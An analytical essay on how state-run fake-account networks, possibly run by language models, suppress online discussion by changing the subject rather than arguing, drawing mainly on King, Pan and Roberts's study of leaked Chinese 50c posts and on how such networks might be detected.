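# Distraction or rebuttal: how fake-account networks run by language models might suppress online discussion, and how to detect them

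## Fake-account campaigns, and how distraction differs from rebuttal

A fake-account campaign is an organised effort to post on social media under identities that hide who is writing. Governments, political parties and businesses all run them, some with paid staff and some with software. The aim is often to promote a product or candidate, or to improve a country's reputation. But an operator may also want to stop an existing discussion, for example because it embarrasses an official or is drawing people towards a protest.

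The standard example of a fake-account campaign is China's "50 cent party", internet users' name for the government's commenters, after a rumour that each post earned its writer 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents). Posts that these commenters write at the government's direction, while posing as ordinary citizens, are called 50c posts. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examined 50c posts recovered from leaked emails and found that they almost never argued and mostly changed the subject. Most people who have thought about such campaigns expect hired commenters to argue. The paper found near agreement among journalists, academics and users that the 50 cent party picked fights with the government's critics. Its evidence for the users' view was 128 posts by people whom others online had accused of belonging to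 the party. About 65 percent of these posts argued a disputed point or taunted foreign countries, and only 5 percent were plain cheerleading.

The accusers seem to have suspected the wrong people, including a comedian, a marketing executive and a former chief economist of the World Bank. A stranger who argues for the government looks like someone paid to do it, but a cheerful post about a public holiday arouses no suspicion.

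### Personas and the people behind them

A persona is the invented identity under which a fake account posts. It may have a name, a photograph, a job and a home town. A persona network is a set of personas that one operator runs so that they look like independent people. The network's influence comes mostly from this apparent independence. A reader who sees forty strangers express indifference to a protest can reasonably take that as evidence of the town's mood, but not if the reader knows that one press officer wrote all forty posts.

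Some posts written to order come from real people rather than personas. King and colleagues took 498 accounts on the Chinese microblogging site Weibo from the leaked emails and sorted them into two groups. As far as they could tell, 296 belonged to real people, usually government employees, who mixed the directed posts with others about their children, sports teams and pop stars. The other 202 were pseudonymous and, apart from advertisements, published almost nothing but directed posts. Only those 202 are personas in the strict sense, so a search for invented identities would have missed more than half of the accounts.

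Government agencies wrote 99.3 percent of the posts in that operation, and the researchers looked for signs of automation and found none. Other operations have drawn on a wider mix of people. *Turning the Virtual Tables* (Sanovich, Stukal and Tucker, 2016), a study of how the Russian government has dealt with opposition online, describes leaks about the youth movement Nashi. According to the leaks, Nashi paid small fees to thousands of low-skilled commenters and set aside far larger sums for a few popular bloggers whom readers took to be independent. Private contractors may also do this work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents in which a Chinese company, GoLaxy, appears to use AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Police forces seem to run networks too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes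 an operation linked to Chinese law enforcement, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Bots are accounts that software runs without a person writing each post. According to Sanovich and colleagues, they are mainly used to clutter conversations with "digital dust" or to distort the rankings and search results through which people find things to read. The Russian search company Yandex closed its list of the most popular blog posts in 2009, after bots had swamped it with mostly pro-government entries. However, only slightly more than half of the Russian political bots whose leaning the team could identify favoured the government.

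A language model is an AI system that writes text in response to instructions. People could spot older bots because they mostly repeated themselves, but a language model can word the same point in a thousand ways, using the slang of whichever group it is addressing. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act with little human input, for example by opening accounts and posting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents by their ability to plan and to carry a task through several steps when the outcome is uncertain.

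Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe what agents would add to a persona network. Each persona could keep a memory and a stable character for months. The network could pursue one aim while its members varied in tone and timing, and it could adjust within minutes to what real users liked or ignored. One operator might then manage thousands of personas that would once have needed a large staff. Much of this is projection, as the paper says. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, distinguishes such swarms from ordinary botnets, coordinated synthetic personas, and human-led campaigns that use AI for some of the work. It finds no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The police operation that OpenAI described, which had hundreds of employees, was a human-led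 campaign.

### Delete, frighten, rebut, distract

An operator who dislikes a discussion can delete it, frighten the people in it, rebut it or distract from it.

Deletion requires power over the platform, which a government usually has at home but not abroad. Sanovich and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese censors removed around 13 percent of all social media posts, mostly within a day. Fear deters people from posting. The state may threaten them with prison, or personas may heap abuse on them until they give up. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained that the Chinese authorities punish selectively, targeting journalists, activists and people with large followings, and rarely punish ordinary users.

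Rebuttal answers critics or defends a disputed claim. Distraction tries to move attention to another subject without answering critics. Existing classifications do not always separate the two. Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction (anything that makes information slower or harder to reach, including deletion) and flooding, and rebuttal has no obvious place in that scheme. Sanovich and colleagues classify by what the user experiences, which can be offline pressure, technical restrictions or direct engagement, and they count both advocacy and distraction as engagement. Both schemes suit their purposes, but the difference between rebuttal and distraction matters a lot to anyone who wants to find fake accounts by what they post.

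Suppose a city plans to close a hospital, St Anne's, and a nurse posts: "Town hall steps, Saturday noon, bring your neighbours. #KeepStAnnes". Someone running a network of fake accounts might post any of the following under the hashtag.

- A rebutting post: "St Anne's has failed three inspections and the new hospital is ten minutes away. Nobody is losing their care. #KeepStAnnes"
- A distracting post: "Cherry trees are out along the canal this morning! So proud to live here. #KeepStAnnes"
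- An attacking post: "The nurse behind #KeepStAnnes lost her last job for stealing. Ask her about it."

The rebutting post keeps everyone talking about the hospital. It also contains claims that a fact-checker could look up, and if the inspections never happened, the post is evidence against the operator. The attacking post also makes a claim that someone could check, but about the nurse. It pulls attention away from the closure, though its main effect may be to deter the next person thinking of organising something. The distracting post, about the cherry trees being out, makes no claim worth checking and gives a moderator no reason to remove it. It is odd only because it appears under a hashtag about a hospital and, perhaps, because four hundred similar posts arrived the same morning.

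Real posts often don't fit neatly into either category. A persona might praise the city's spending on health without mentioning St Anne's, which neither answers the nurse nor quite changes the subject. King and colleagues put such posts in a separate category, "non-argumentative praise or suggestions". A post in this category might thank the government for a housing scheme without arguing with anyone. How a researcher classifies this middle group can substantially change the measured share of distraction.

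Flooding is posting so much, whatever the content, that other posts become harder to find. A thousand copies of the inspection claim would push the nurse's notice down the page just as well as a thousand pictures of cherry trees, and a single picture of a cherry tree distracts without flooding. Roberts instead defines flooding as "censorship through distraction or dilution of information", which makes the content part of the definition. Her definition fits the Chinese case, but it settles in advance whether operators who post in bulk also change the subject, which should be determined from evidence. Some operators evidently mix their material. The tactics that OpenAI found in the police operation's reports included filling critical conversations with "pro-CCP or irrelevant content" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), alongside abuse and false complaints to platforms.

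### Three meanings of success

A campaign that "suppressed" a discussion may have reduced how many people saw it, how many took part in it, or how many acted on it offline. Any of these can happen without the others. The operator may bury the nurse's notice so deep that no newcomer finds it, while the three hundred people already in her group chat still turn up on Saturday. Abuse may drive her and her friends off the platform while their old posts continue to circulate. Or the whole city may read about the closure and complain about it for a week, but stay at home.

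A government may mind some of these much more than others. King and colleagues use the term "collective action potential" for the likelihood that a discussion leads people to gather or protest offline. They argue that the Chinese authorities tolerate a great deal of complaint and save their efforts for discussions with that potential. If so, a count of critical posts would be a poor measure of whether the policy works.

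Roberts's testimony gives an example of one measure rising as another falls. During protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, and use of Instagram from mainland China went down. Anyone who had looked only at Instagram would have called the block a success. But people who were used to the app looked for a way around the block, and Roberts and a co-author, William Hobbs, believe they downloaded millions of VPNs, programs that bypass such blocks. They then also began to use Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which China had blocked long before. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts attributed part of the reaction to the block's visibility, because open censorship signals that the government has something to hide. Distraction is different from blocking and may well provoke no such reaction, but a researcher who can see only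 one platform would have the same difficulty judging its effect.

"Fewer" also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the campaign. Most online discussions fade within days even without interference, so a hashtag that goes quiet after a wave of posts about cherry trees might have gone quiet anyway. King and colleagues acknowledged that they could count and classify the posts but could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone. Operators' reports of success are weak evidence because staff write them for their superiors.

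### Judging a detector

A detector is a program that flags posts or accounts it rates as probably fake. Its recall is the share of fake posts that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine posts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are fake, and it depends on how common fakes are as well as on the detector. If *p* is the proportion of posts that are fake, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). King and colleagues estimated that the government wrote about 1 in 178 posts on Chinese commercial sites. At that rate, 178,000 posts would include 1,000 fakes. A detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would catch 900 of them but also flag 1,770 genuine posts, so only about a third of the flagged posts would be fake. (The totals in the same study, 212 million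 out of some 80 billion, come to nearer 1 in 380, which would lower the precision to about a fifth.) Under a hashtag where one post in ten is fake, the same detector's precision would be 91 percent. Overall accuracy is a bad measure when fakes are rare. On the Chinese sites, a program that passed every post as genuine would be more than 99 percent accurate and catch nothing. King and colleagues give the example of a model that never predicts war between any two countries in any year, which would have been right about 99.9 percent of the time since 1945.

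### Open questions

It is unclear whether states in general use distraction or whether the Chinese operation was unusual. The best records of that operation come from the emails of a single district, and the Russian material looks more varied.

Does distraction work, and on which of the three outcomes? In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion unsettled. Whether these campaigns can stop people from talking is a separate question.

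Networks run by language models might behave differently, partly because they make rebuttal easier. An official with another job to do can copy out a patriotic slogan in seconds, while a good answer to a critic takes knowledge and time. King and colleagues themselves consider the possibility that the commenters they studied cheered because nobody had much reason to do better. A language model can produce the answer about as easily as the slogan, so an operator no longer has to avoid arguing to save effort.

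Detectors can look for false claims, but the posts about the cherry trees contain none. They can also look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues favour this approach, although they concede that genuine grassroots movements also post in bursts. A third option is to look for a sudden rise in volume together with a drift away from the subject, but detectors must then distinguish a persona network from residents who really are pleased about their town's cherry trees.

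## Theory: why changing the subject might silence a discussion

In theory, distraction can silence a discussion because people read only a small part of what others post, so an operator who fills the page has some control over what they see. Replies to a critic fill that space with more discussion of the critic's subject, whereas posts about something unrelated, such as cherry trees, crowd it out. Protests should be especially easy to disrupt this way, because most people will join one only if they expect others to come, and they judge this partly from the posts they happen to see.

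### Attention and the price of information

Roberts's doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), analyzes news in terms of the time and effort people need to get it. Most people follow politics as a sideline, so they read whatever is easiest to get, such as the front page of their usual newspaper or a story a friend has shared. They are less likely to see information that is hard to reach or that they have to piece together from scattered sources. A government can therefore keep a story from most of the public without banning it, by making it slightly harder to find or by making other stories easier to find.

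In her book *Censored* (2018), Roberts compares censorship to a tax on information. Fear deters only people who know about the threat, and visible censorship tends to make them curious or angry. Friction makes a particular piece of information harder to get. Flooding leaves that information as easy to get as before but makes the alternatives easier to get, so it does not draw attention to what the government wants to hide.

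Small inconveniences do seem to put people off. In 2010, after Google stopped censoring its search results in China, the government slowed the company's services and let through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. The delays cannot explain the whole decline, because the government had also blocked Google's uncensored Hong Kong site, and some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu. Most of the young Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the delays. *Censored* reports a 2015 survey of urban residents in which only 5 percent had ever got around the national firewall. The others mostly said that they did not know how, could not be bothered or had no reason to, and few mentioned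 fear.

All of this evidence is about friction, and a post about cherry trees doesn't slow anyone's connection. It could still draw attention away from the news about the hospital in either of two ways. People might find it an easier, more enjoyable alternative and read it instead, or it might make the news harder to find. *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022), a study of pro-government bots in Russia, describes the second way, in which a mass of irrelevant information makes opposition news slower to find. Posts used for this purpose can be dull, provided that readers have to scroll past them.

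### A worked example

Suppose residents have written 2,000 posts under #KeepStAnnes, and a reader looks at 50 of them at random. All 50 are about the hospital. An operator then adds 3,500 posts about cherry trees. Now 36 percent of the posts under the hashtag are genuine, so a reader who looks at a random 50 sees about 18 genuine posts on average.

Now suppose the platform ranks posts by engagement (likes, replies and shares). Few people respond to the posts about cherry trees, so the platform gives each of them one-twentieth of the weight of a genuine post. The 3,500 irrelevant posts then count as 175, and the reader sees about 46 genuine posts. To reduce that number to 18 again, the operator would need 70,000 irrelevant posts instead of 3,500. In general, someone who looks at *n* posts will see about *nG* / (*G* + *wD*) genuine ones, where *G* is the number of genuine posts, *D* is the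 number of irrelevant posts, and *w* is the weight of an irrelevant post relative to a genuine one.

Posting in volume therefore suppresses discussion mainly where the ranking does not discount it, such as on a page that shows the newest posts first. An operator could also try to raise *w* by having personas like and reply to one another, or by posting things that people enjoy.

The flood does more damage to an invitation than to a complaint. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 genuine posts give the time and place of Saturday's gathering. If the ranking does not discount the flood's posts, our reader's chance of seeing at least one of those 20 falls from about 40 percent to 17 percent. But perhaps she will go only if her neighbour goes too, and each must find the notice separately. The chance that both see it falls from about 16 percent to 3 percent. The flood therefore cuts one person's chance by a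 little more than half, but the pair's by more than four-fifths. Neighbours also talk to each other, though, so it may be enough for one of them to see the notice.

### Why protest depends on what others know

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who lead them. In the model, each person has a private opinion of the government and a public one. Taking a side in public brings rewards, such as company and approval, that grow with the number of people already on that side. Hiding one's real opinion is also distressing, most of all for those who feel most strongly. So people who dislike the government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and each joins once it looks strong enough to them.

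In a group of ten residents, one might protest whatever happens, another only if one person already has, a third only if two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up protesting. But if the second resident never hears about the first, only one person protests, although nobody's opinion of the closure has changed. Kuran's main case is Iran, which a CIA study judged to be an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell.

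A flood could interfere with this process by hiding the early protesters from the people who would have followed them. It might also make the critics look like a small part of the town, because a reader who sees 18 posts about the hospital among 32 about other things may conclude that most people are concerned with something else. Stukal and colleagues also suggest that bots could discourage protest by making a government look more popular than it is. King and colleagues doubt that the Chinese posts work this way. They point out that irrelevant posts don't change the ratio of praise to criticism, and nobody has established whether a lower share of criticism among all posts changes what people believe.

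Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, uses a small model to show how much expectations alone can matter. A revolt succeeds if at least three of ten people join. Success is worth 1 to everybody, and each person has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1. A person joins if the chance that joining will tip the result is greater than her cost. That chance depends on how likely the others are to join, and everyone's expectations are correct at three levels of participation: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 percent, or each joins with a probability of about 28 percent. The people and their grievances are the same in all three cases, but the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts at 3.6 percent and more than half the time at 28 percent. The model doesn't explain how a population comes to hold one set of expectations rather than another, so it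 leaves open whether a wave of posts could move people between them.

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, adds that a message can reach everyone and still fail. Two colleagues are riding home at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout, but if one isn't sure that the other heard it, he stays on the bus. Even if he saw her look up, she may not know that he heard, so she may stay on. They lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a later article, *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe mentions a soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, where each knew that others were listening.

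Chwe observes that censors are usually harshest on public communication, perhaps because it creates common knowledge. Someone who reads a notice about Saturday at the top of a busy hashtag page can assume that everyone else who follows the hashtag has probably read it too. If the notice is thirty posts down, among posts about cherry trees, she may still find it, but she can't count on others having seen it.

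King and colleagues use these theories to explain why a government might tolerate complaints but suppress discussion of protests. People under an autocracy already have many grievances and know that others share them, so one more makes little difference. An organiser who lacks one grievance can use another. News that people are gathering is far more dangerous to the government.

That distinction seems less clear in the East German case. People in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row in autumn 1989. More than 300,000 took part on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann argues that the marches publicly revealed information about how bad the regime was. If she is right, people learned about grievances from the size of the crowds, and a government that lets its citizens complain freely takes a larger risk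 than King and colleagues suppose.

### Where the theory may fail

Readers may ignore irrelevant posts or never see them. In the worked example, everyone reads from one common pool of posts, but many people mostly see posts from accounts they follow, and few choose to follow a bot. Stukal and colleagues describe a Russian bot named Yermolay that had posted more than 12,000 tweets and had six followers. King and colleagues consider it certain that huge bursts of cheerful posts distract people to some degree, but they infer this from people's limited attention spans.

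Friction works less well in a crisis, when people badly want news and will go to some trouble to get it. *Censored* presents flooding as useful in crises, but it is not obvious why it would be, since someone worried enough to install a VPN will presumably scroll past posts about cherry trees. The theory is more convincing for people with a mild interest in the hospital, who might have gone along on Saturday if they had seen the notice.

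A flood may also draw attention to what it is meant to hide, as open censorship sometimes does (the "Streisand effect"). *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) analyses one example, China's block on Instagram. *Censored* reports another. It compared pairs of similar posts by similar users, where censors had removed one post in each pair. The users whose posts were removed were more likely than the others to keep writing about the same subject and to complain about censorship.

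These results concern deletion and blocking, which take something away from people. A reader who doesn't recognise a flood has nothing to resent, because she has lost nothing she knows of. If she does recognise it, she may infer from four hundred posts about cherry trees that somebody with resources is worried about #KeepStAnnes, and decide that the campaign is stronger than she had thought. The flood also makes the hashtag look busier, and with 5,500 posts instead of 2,000 it might climb a list of trending topics and reach people who had never heard of the closure. An operator can avoid that by leaving the hashtag out, but then the posts won't get in the way of people who search for it.

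Finally, protesters may not need the public page. Chwe notes that news travels slowly through a tight group in which everyone's friends know one another, but that such a group is better at creating common knowledge because its members can tell what the others have heard. The nurse's group chat may be such a group. If so, a flood on a public platform would only deprive it of new recruits.

### Three reasons to avoid rebuttal, and what cheap text would change

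Even if distraction works, an operator could also argue. A state might choose not to for three plausible reasons, which lead to different expectations about what happens once a language model can write a competent reply for almost nothing.

One possible reason is that arguing prolongs a discussion. King and colleagues think that arguing with people seldom ends an argument, and that changing the subject or letting the matter drop usually works better. They cite psychological research in which distraction reduced anger more than dwelling on an issue did, but they rely mostly on common experience. The worked example supports them to some extent. If the operator had posted 3,500 rebuttals instead of posts about cherry trees, all 50 posts in front of the reader would still be about the hospital. The nurse and her friends would answer some of the rebuttals, and on a platform that ranks by engagement,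 their answers would push the subject further up the page. This would still be true if the operator could generate text cheaply, so by this reasoning the operator should keep using distraction, with more posts and more varied wording.

Another explanation is that arguing well takes skilled workers. Stukal and colleagues report that the Kremlin told regional governors to pay more attention to social media, but that the employees responsible often lacked the skills and used bots to inflate their activity figures. If a lack of skill is the obstacle, a language model removes most of it, and operators would be likely to switch to rebuttal.

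The same example suggests a less dramatic outcome, in which employees use the model to produce the same slogans faster. If their superiors count posts, they have no reason to write better ones, even when the model makes good writing easy. So if a state kept cheerleading after adopting language models, the reason might be that arguing prolongs discussion, or that employees were still judged by how many posts they wrote.

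The remaining explanation is that the government wants to read the criticism. China's leaders have to supervise officials in 2,862 counties and some 700,000 villages, and King and colleagues argue that complaints on social media help the leaders judge which officials are failing. Thousands of fake posts defending those officials would spoil that information. This fits the same team's earlier study of deletion, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors got to them, then checked which had disappeared. Censors were more likely to delete posts connected with collective action, whether the posts supported or attacked the government. Harsh criticism of the government did not make deletion more likely.

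The weakness of this explanation is that Beijing benefits from the criticism, but local offices write many of the posts. A district official whom residents call corrupt would surely want someone to answer them or drown them out. So the explanation works only if higher authorities can stop local offices from defending themselves.

If the government wants to keep learning about its county officials from criticism at home, it should continue to distract there, whatever text costs to produce. It learns little about those officials from foreigners' criticism, so it has no such reason to hold back abroad, and cheap text should bring more argument and more attacks on critics there.

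| Why the state avoids rebuttal | Expected at home when text is nearly free | Expected abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Argument feeds the discussion | Distraction | Distraction |
| Good argument takes skilled labour | Rebuttal | Rebuttal |
| The government wants undistorted criticism | Distraction | Argument and attack |

Behaviour at home is the better test of the labour explanation, because only that explanation predicts a change there. Behaviour abroad is harder to interpret. The top row's prediction of distraction assumes that the operator wants to end a discussion, but a government posting in another country may want to persuade foreigners or set them against each other, which requires saying something they will respond to. A government could therefore argue with people abroad and still firmly believe that arguing with critics at home only encourages them.

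## Leaked emails: what Chinese government commenters wrote

The best evidence of how a government responds to domestic critics comes from the email account of one district office. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger called Xiaolan published the 2013 and 2014 emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, south-eastern China. Journalists reported a few examples, but the archive was too disorderly for them to do much more. Commenters had submitted their work as screenshots, spreadsheets, slides, Word files and text pasted into other emails.

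King and colleagues went through the leaked emails by hand and with text-extraction software. They identified 2,341 emails, sent between February 2013 and November 2014, of which 1,208 contained 50c posts, usually several. This gave them 43,757 posts that they knew were the government's work. Earlier researchers had mostly guessed which posts were official, often by their official-sounding wording, so their guesses partly determined their findings.

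In most of the emails, commenters sent the propaganda office copies of their finished posts to claim credit, or the office reported to its own superiors. More than 200 government bodies took part. The propaganda office wrote 9,159 of the posts and the commerce bureau wrote 2,343, while others came from the tax bureau, the sports bureau, the district court and individual villages. The team identified the writers of all but 281 posts. It found no evidence that commenters were paid extra, and guessed that commenting was part of their job.

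The archive is probably genuine. The team checked many of the names, phone numbers, accounts and posts in the emails against outside sources, and all of them matched. Forging so much disorderly material would also have taken enormous effort. How the emails leaked remains unknown.

### What the posts contained

The team sorted posts into five categories, after setting aside advertisements, jokes and purely personal posts. The examples here all come from Zhanggong.

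- Taunting of foreign countries. One post ridiculed the United States for wanting China to perish while promising its people a better life.
- Argumentative praise or criticism, which takes a side on something controversial. A popular Weibo user had remarked that a villa in New York cost less than one in Beijing, and a commenter replied that the "villa" was a warehouse more than four hours' drive from the city.
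- Non-argumentative praise or suggestions. One post hoped that the local Party secretary would do more for education and health care.
- Factual reporting, such as a notice that small vehicles could use the motorway free of charge over a holiday.
- Cheerleading, which covers patriotism, inspirational slogans, revolutionary heroes and local celebrations. One post read, in full, "I love China".

The team first sorted 200 of the leaked posts, chosen at random, and found no taunting or argument. If those two categories had made up even 5 percent of the whole set, the chance of finding none in a random 200 would have been less than 1 in 28,000. Further searching turned up a few, including the one about the warehouse.

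To estimate each category's share of the leaked posts, the team used ReadMe, a program that compares the wording of the whole set with the wording of each hand-sorted category and calculates the proportions directly. Labelling the posts one by one could have given misleading results. If a program mislabelled one in ten cheerleading posts as argument, it would report about 8 percent argument in a set that was 80 percent cheerleading and contained no argument. ReadMe estimated that about 80 percent of the leaked posts were cheerleading and 14 percent were non-argumentative praise or suggestions, with argument and taunting close to zero.

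Commenters might have sent in their cheerful posts for credit and left out their arguments, so the team downloaded all 167,977 posts it could find from the 498 Weibo accounts in the emails. Compared with the emailed posts, argument rose to 6 percent and cheerleading fell to 51 percent, with most of the difference going to factual reporting and mild praise. The emails therefore seem to slightly overstate how cheerful the commenters were. But some of the arguments may have been personal, because many of the accounts belonged to real government employees who also posted their own opinions. Argument and taunting made up 11 percent of the posts on those employees' accounts, compared with 5 percent on the pseudonymous ones.

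These categories mostly describe the text of a post, not the conversation around it. A tribute to revolutionary martyrs is a distraction in a thread about a riot, but it is relevant on Martyrs' Day. Where the emails recorded the site, 53 percent of the posts had gone to government websites, where angry discussions seem unlikely. The figures therefore show that Zhanggong's commenters rarely argued, but not how often they changed a subject that other people were discussing.

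### Finding commenters without reading their posts

Zhanggong might be unusual. It once belonged to the Jiangxi Soviet, a territory that Mao Zedong and other Communist leaders founded in 1931, so its officials may write more about martyrs than officials elsewhere do. To study other places, the team had to identify commenters there without relying on a leak or on the text of the posts. If it had picked out accounts because their posts were cheerful, it would have been certain to find that commenters wrote cheerful posts.

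The team's final rule selects accounts that have commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's Weibo page and have ten or fewer followers. Such an account probably exists for a special purpose, and it can still reach readers by commenting under more popular accounts. The rule finds pseudonymous accounts but misses employees who post under their own names. The team accepted this because the two groups had written similar things in Zhanggong.

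In Zhanggong, the rule found 1,031 accounts, 829 of which did not appear in the emails. The team then randomly selected 100 of the 1,338 counties (out of 2,862) that were organised like Zhanggong, and collected up to 45 recent posts from each account the rule found there.

| Posts | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions without argument | Factual reporting | Argument or taunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
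| In the leaked emails | about 80% | 14% | very few | near 0% |
| By the 498 Weibo accounts in the emails | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| By accounts the rule found in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | about 4% |
| By accounts the rule found in 100 counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |
| By people whom other users accused of being 50c | 5% | 22% | 8% | 65% |

The 65 percent in the last row combines 36 percent that argued and 29 percent that taunted foreign countries. Argument and taunting were more common in the national sample than in the emails, but still about one-eighth as common as among the accused.

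However, the rule may favour cheerful accounts even though it doesn't use the text of their posts. It selects only people who respond to the county government's own page, where there may be few critics to argue with. The sample would miss a commenter whose job was to answer critics on other pages and who never responded to the county's page.

The rule could also pick up genuine residents who had few followers and liked to comment on local news. To test for this, the researchers posed as ordinary citizens and sent the account holders private messages on Weibo. They praised each person's comments as inspiring and asked about any experience of "public opinion guidance management" or online commenting. They put the same question to known commenters from the emails and to a random sample of accounts that had more than ten followers and did not engage with government pages. About 6.5 percent of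 the people they messaged replied.

Of those who replied, 59 percent of the suspected commenters said yes, as did 57 percent of the known commenters and 19 percent of the random sample. If the rates for the known commenters and the random sample hold generally, the suspects should all be commenters. But the team kept the number of replies secret to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot judge how much chance might have affected the percentages. If the true rate among the suspects were 49 percent, for example, about a fifth of them would not be commenters.

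The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Nearly a fifth of people with no apparent connection to the government said yes, so the question was easy to agree to. A retired teacher who enjoyed commenting on the county's page might well have said yes too, especially after a compliment. Using genuine residents who commented on government pages as the comparison group would have been a stricter test, though it is hard to see how anyone could have assembled such a sample. The survey is good evidence that most of the people the rule identifies are government commenters, but weaker evidence that all of them are.

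### Estimating 448 million posts a year

The study is best known for estimating that the government wrote 448 million posts in 2013. The team extrapolated this figure from the Zhanggong data in four steps.

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from the 365 days beginning on 11 February 2013. They also contain 202 of the 1,031 pseudonymous accounts in the district. The team assumed that the emails held the same fraction of the posts, which gives 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000 posts for Zhanggong.
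2. Nationally, 62 percent of city residents used the internet. Applied to Zhanggong's 468,461 people, that rate gives about 290,000 users and 0.531 posts per user.
3. Using 62 percent for Jiangxi's urban population and 27.5 percent for its rural population gives 20.05 million users in the province. At 0.531 posts each, they correspond to 10.65 million posts.
4. The team divided the 10.65 million posts by 14.68 million Jiangxi users to get 0.7255 posts per user, then multiplied by China's 617.58 million users to reach 448 million.

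The paper uses 20.05 million internet users in Jiangxi in the third step but 14.68 million in the fourth, and doesn't explain why. If the national rates apply throughout, the number of posts per user stays at 0.531 and the total for China is about 328 million.

The published total of 448 million could still be right, but only with an assumption about Zhanggong that the paper does not make. The lower figure for Jiangxi suggests that people there used the internet less than the national rates imply, and the same was probably true in Zhanggong. Reducing the district's number of users by the same proportion raises the rate to about 0.7255 posts per user and brings the total back to 448 million.

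A second mistake affects the study's figure of one government post in every 178 on commercial sites. The study's own totals give about 1 in 380. The team divided the number of posts on commercial sites by all 448 million government posts, although it estimated that more than half of those were on government websites. With the lower total of 328 million government posts, the share would be nearer 1 in 520. The press repeated the 1 in 178 figure, and Techdirt's *Study* (2016) put it in the headline.

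Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the first step. That step multiplies the number of posts in the emails by five to cover 829 accounts that only the rule and the survey connect to the government. If none of those accounts belonged to commenters, the national total would fall to about 88 million. The rest of the calculation assumes that one district's habits hold for the whole country. The team gave no margin of error and instead listed its assumptions so that others could change them. An earlier draft, circulated as *Social Media and China*, put the total at 488 million. The estimate is good enough to show that the operation was very large, but not precise enough to justify three significant figures.

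### Distraction or routine propaganda?

What the posts said is much better established than why they were written, because the team inferred their purpose mainly from their timing. The posts came in bursts, and the eight largest bursts account for about 35,000 of the 43,757 posts.

One of these bursts followed riots in Shanshan, in the far western region of Xinjiang, in June 2013. At 5:30 one afternoon the Zhanggong office sent an email that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and described the events as terrorism. By 8:00 that evening it had told the city that it had created hundreds of posts about local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's. The burst reached about 1,100 posts. Another burst, of 3,500 posts, came immediately after an explosion at the railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, in the spring of 2014. Those posts covered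 local political meetings, good governance, people's livelihoods and other subjects unrelated to the explosion.

Together these two bursts contain about a tenth of the leaked posts. By far the largest burst, more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came at Qingming, the spring festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. The others coincided with Martyrs' Day, a Party plenum, the annual meetings of the local legislature and its advisory body, a campaign for the China Dream, and the anniversary of a subsidy for the region. King and colleagues argue that several of these were also times when unrest was a risk. Qingming has a history of protest, partly because people use it to remember those who died at Tiananmen in 1989, and officials expect more trouble during political meetings. The office's instructions to commenters support this argument. It asked them for "positive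 publicity" and for guidance of public opinion during "emergency events", an official term that includes collective unrest.

But a propaganda office unconcerned with protest would also praise martyrs on Martyrs' Day. The holiday bursts could be either distraction or routine propaganda, so the case for distraction depends heavily on Shanshan and Urumqi. Shanshan is more convincing, because the emails show that the office noticed the riots and, within hours, posted about something else. For Urumqi, the only evidence is timing, and over nearly two years a burst on almost any date would have followed some riot or accident in China. The team acknowledges that it could not establish the immediate cause of every burst.

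King and colleagues consider five other readings of their evidence:

- The posts may be an extension of ordinary propaganda work, by staff with little reason to excel. The team calls this "definitely possible", but replies that the bursts cluster around events that might bring people onto the streets, and that traditional propaganda concentrates on shaping opinion.
- Cheerful posts may create a good mood that extends to the government. The team expects any such effect to be small and suggests testing it by experiment.
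- The posts may be there to dilute criticism, which the team thinks unlikely.
- The government may want people to know that it is watching them. The team objects that the public can't tell which posts are official.
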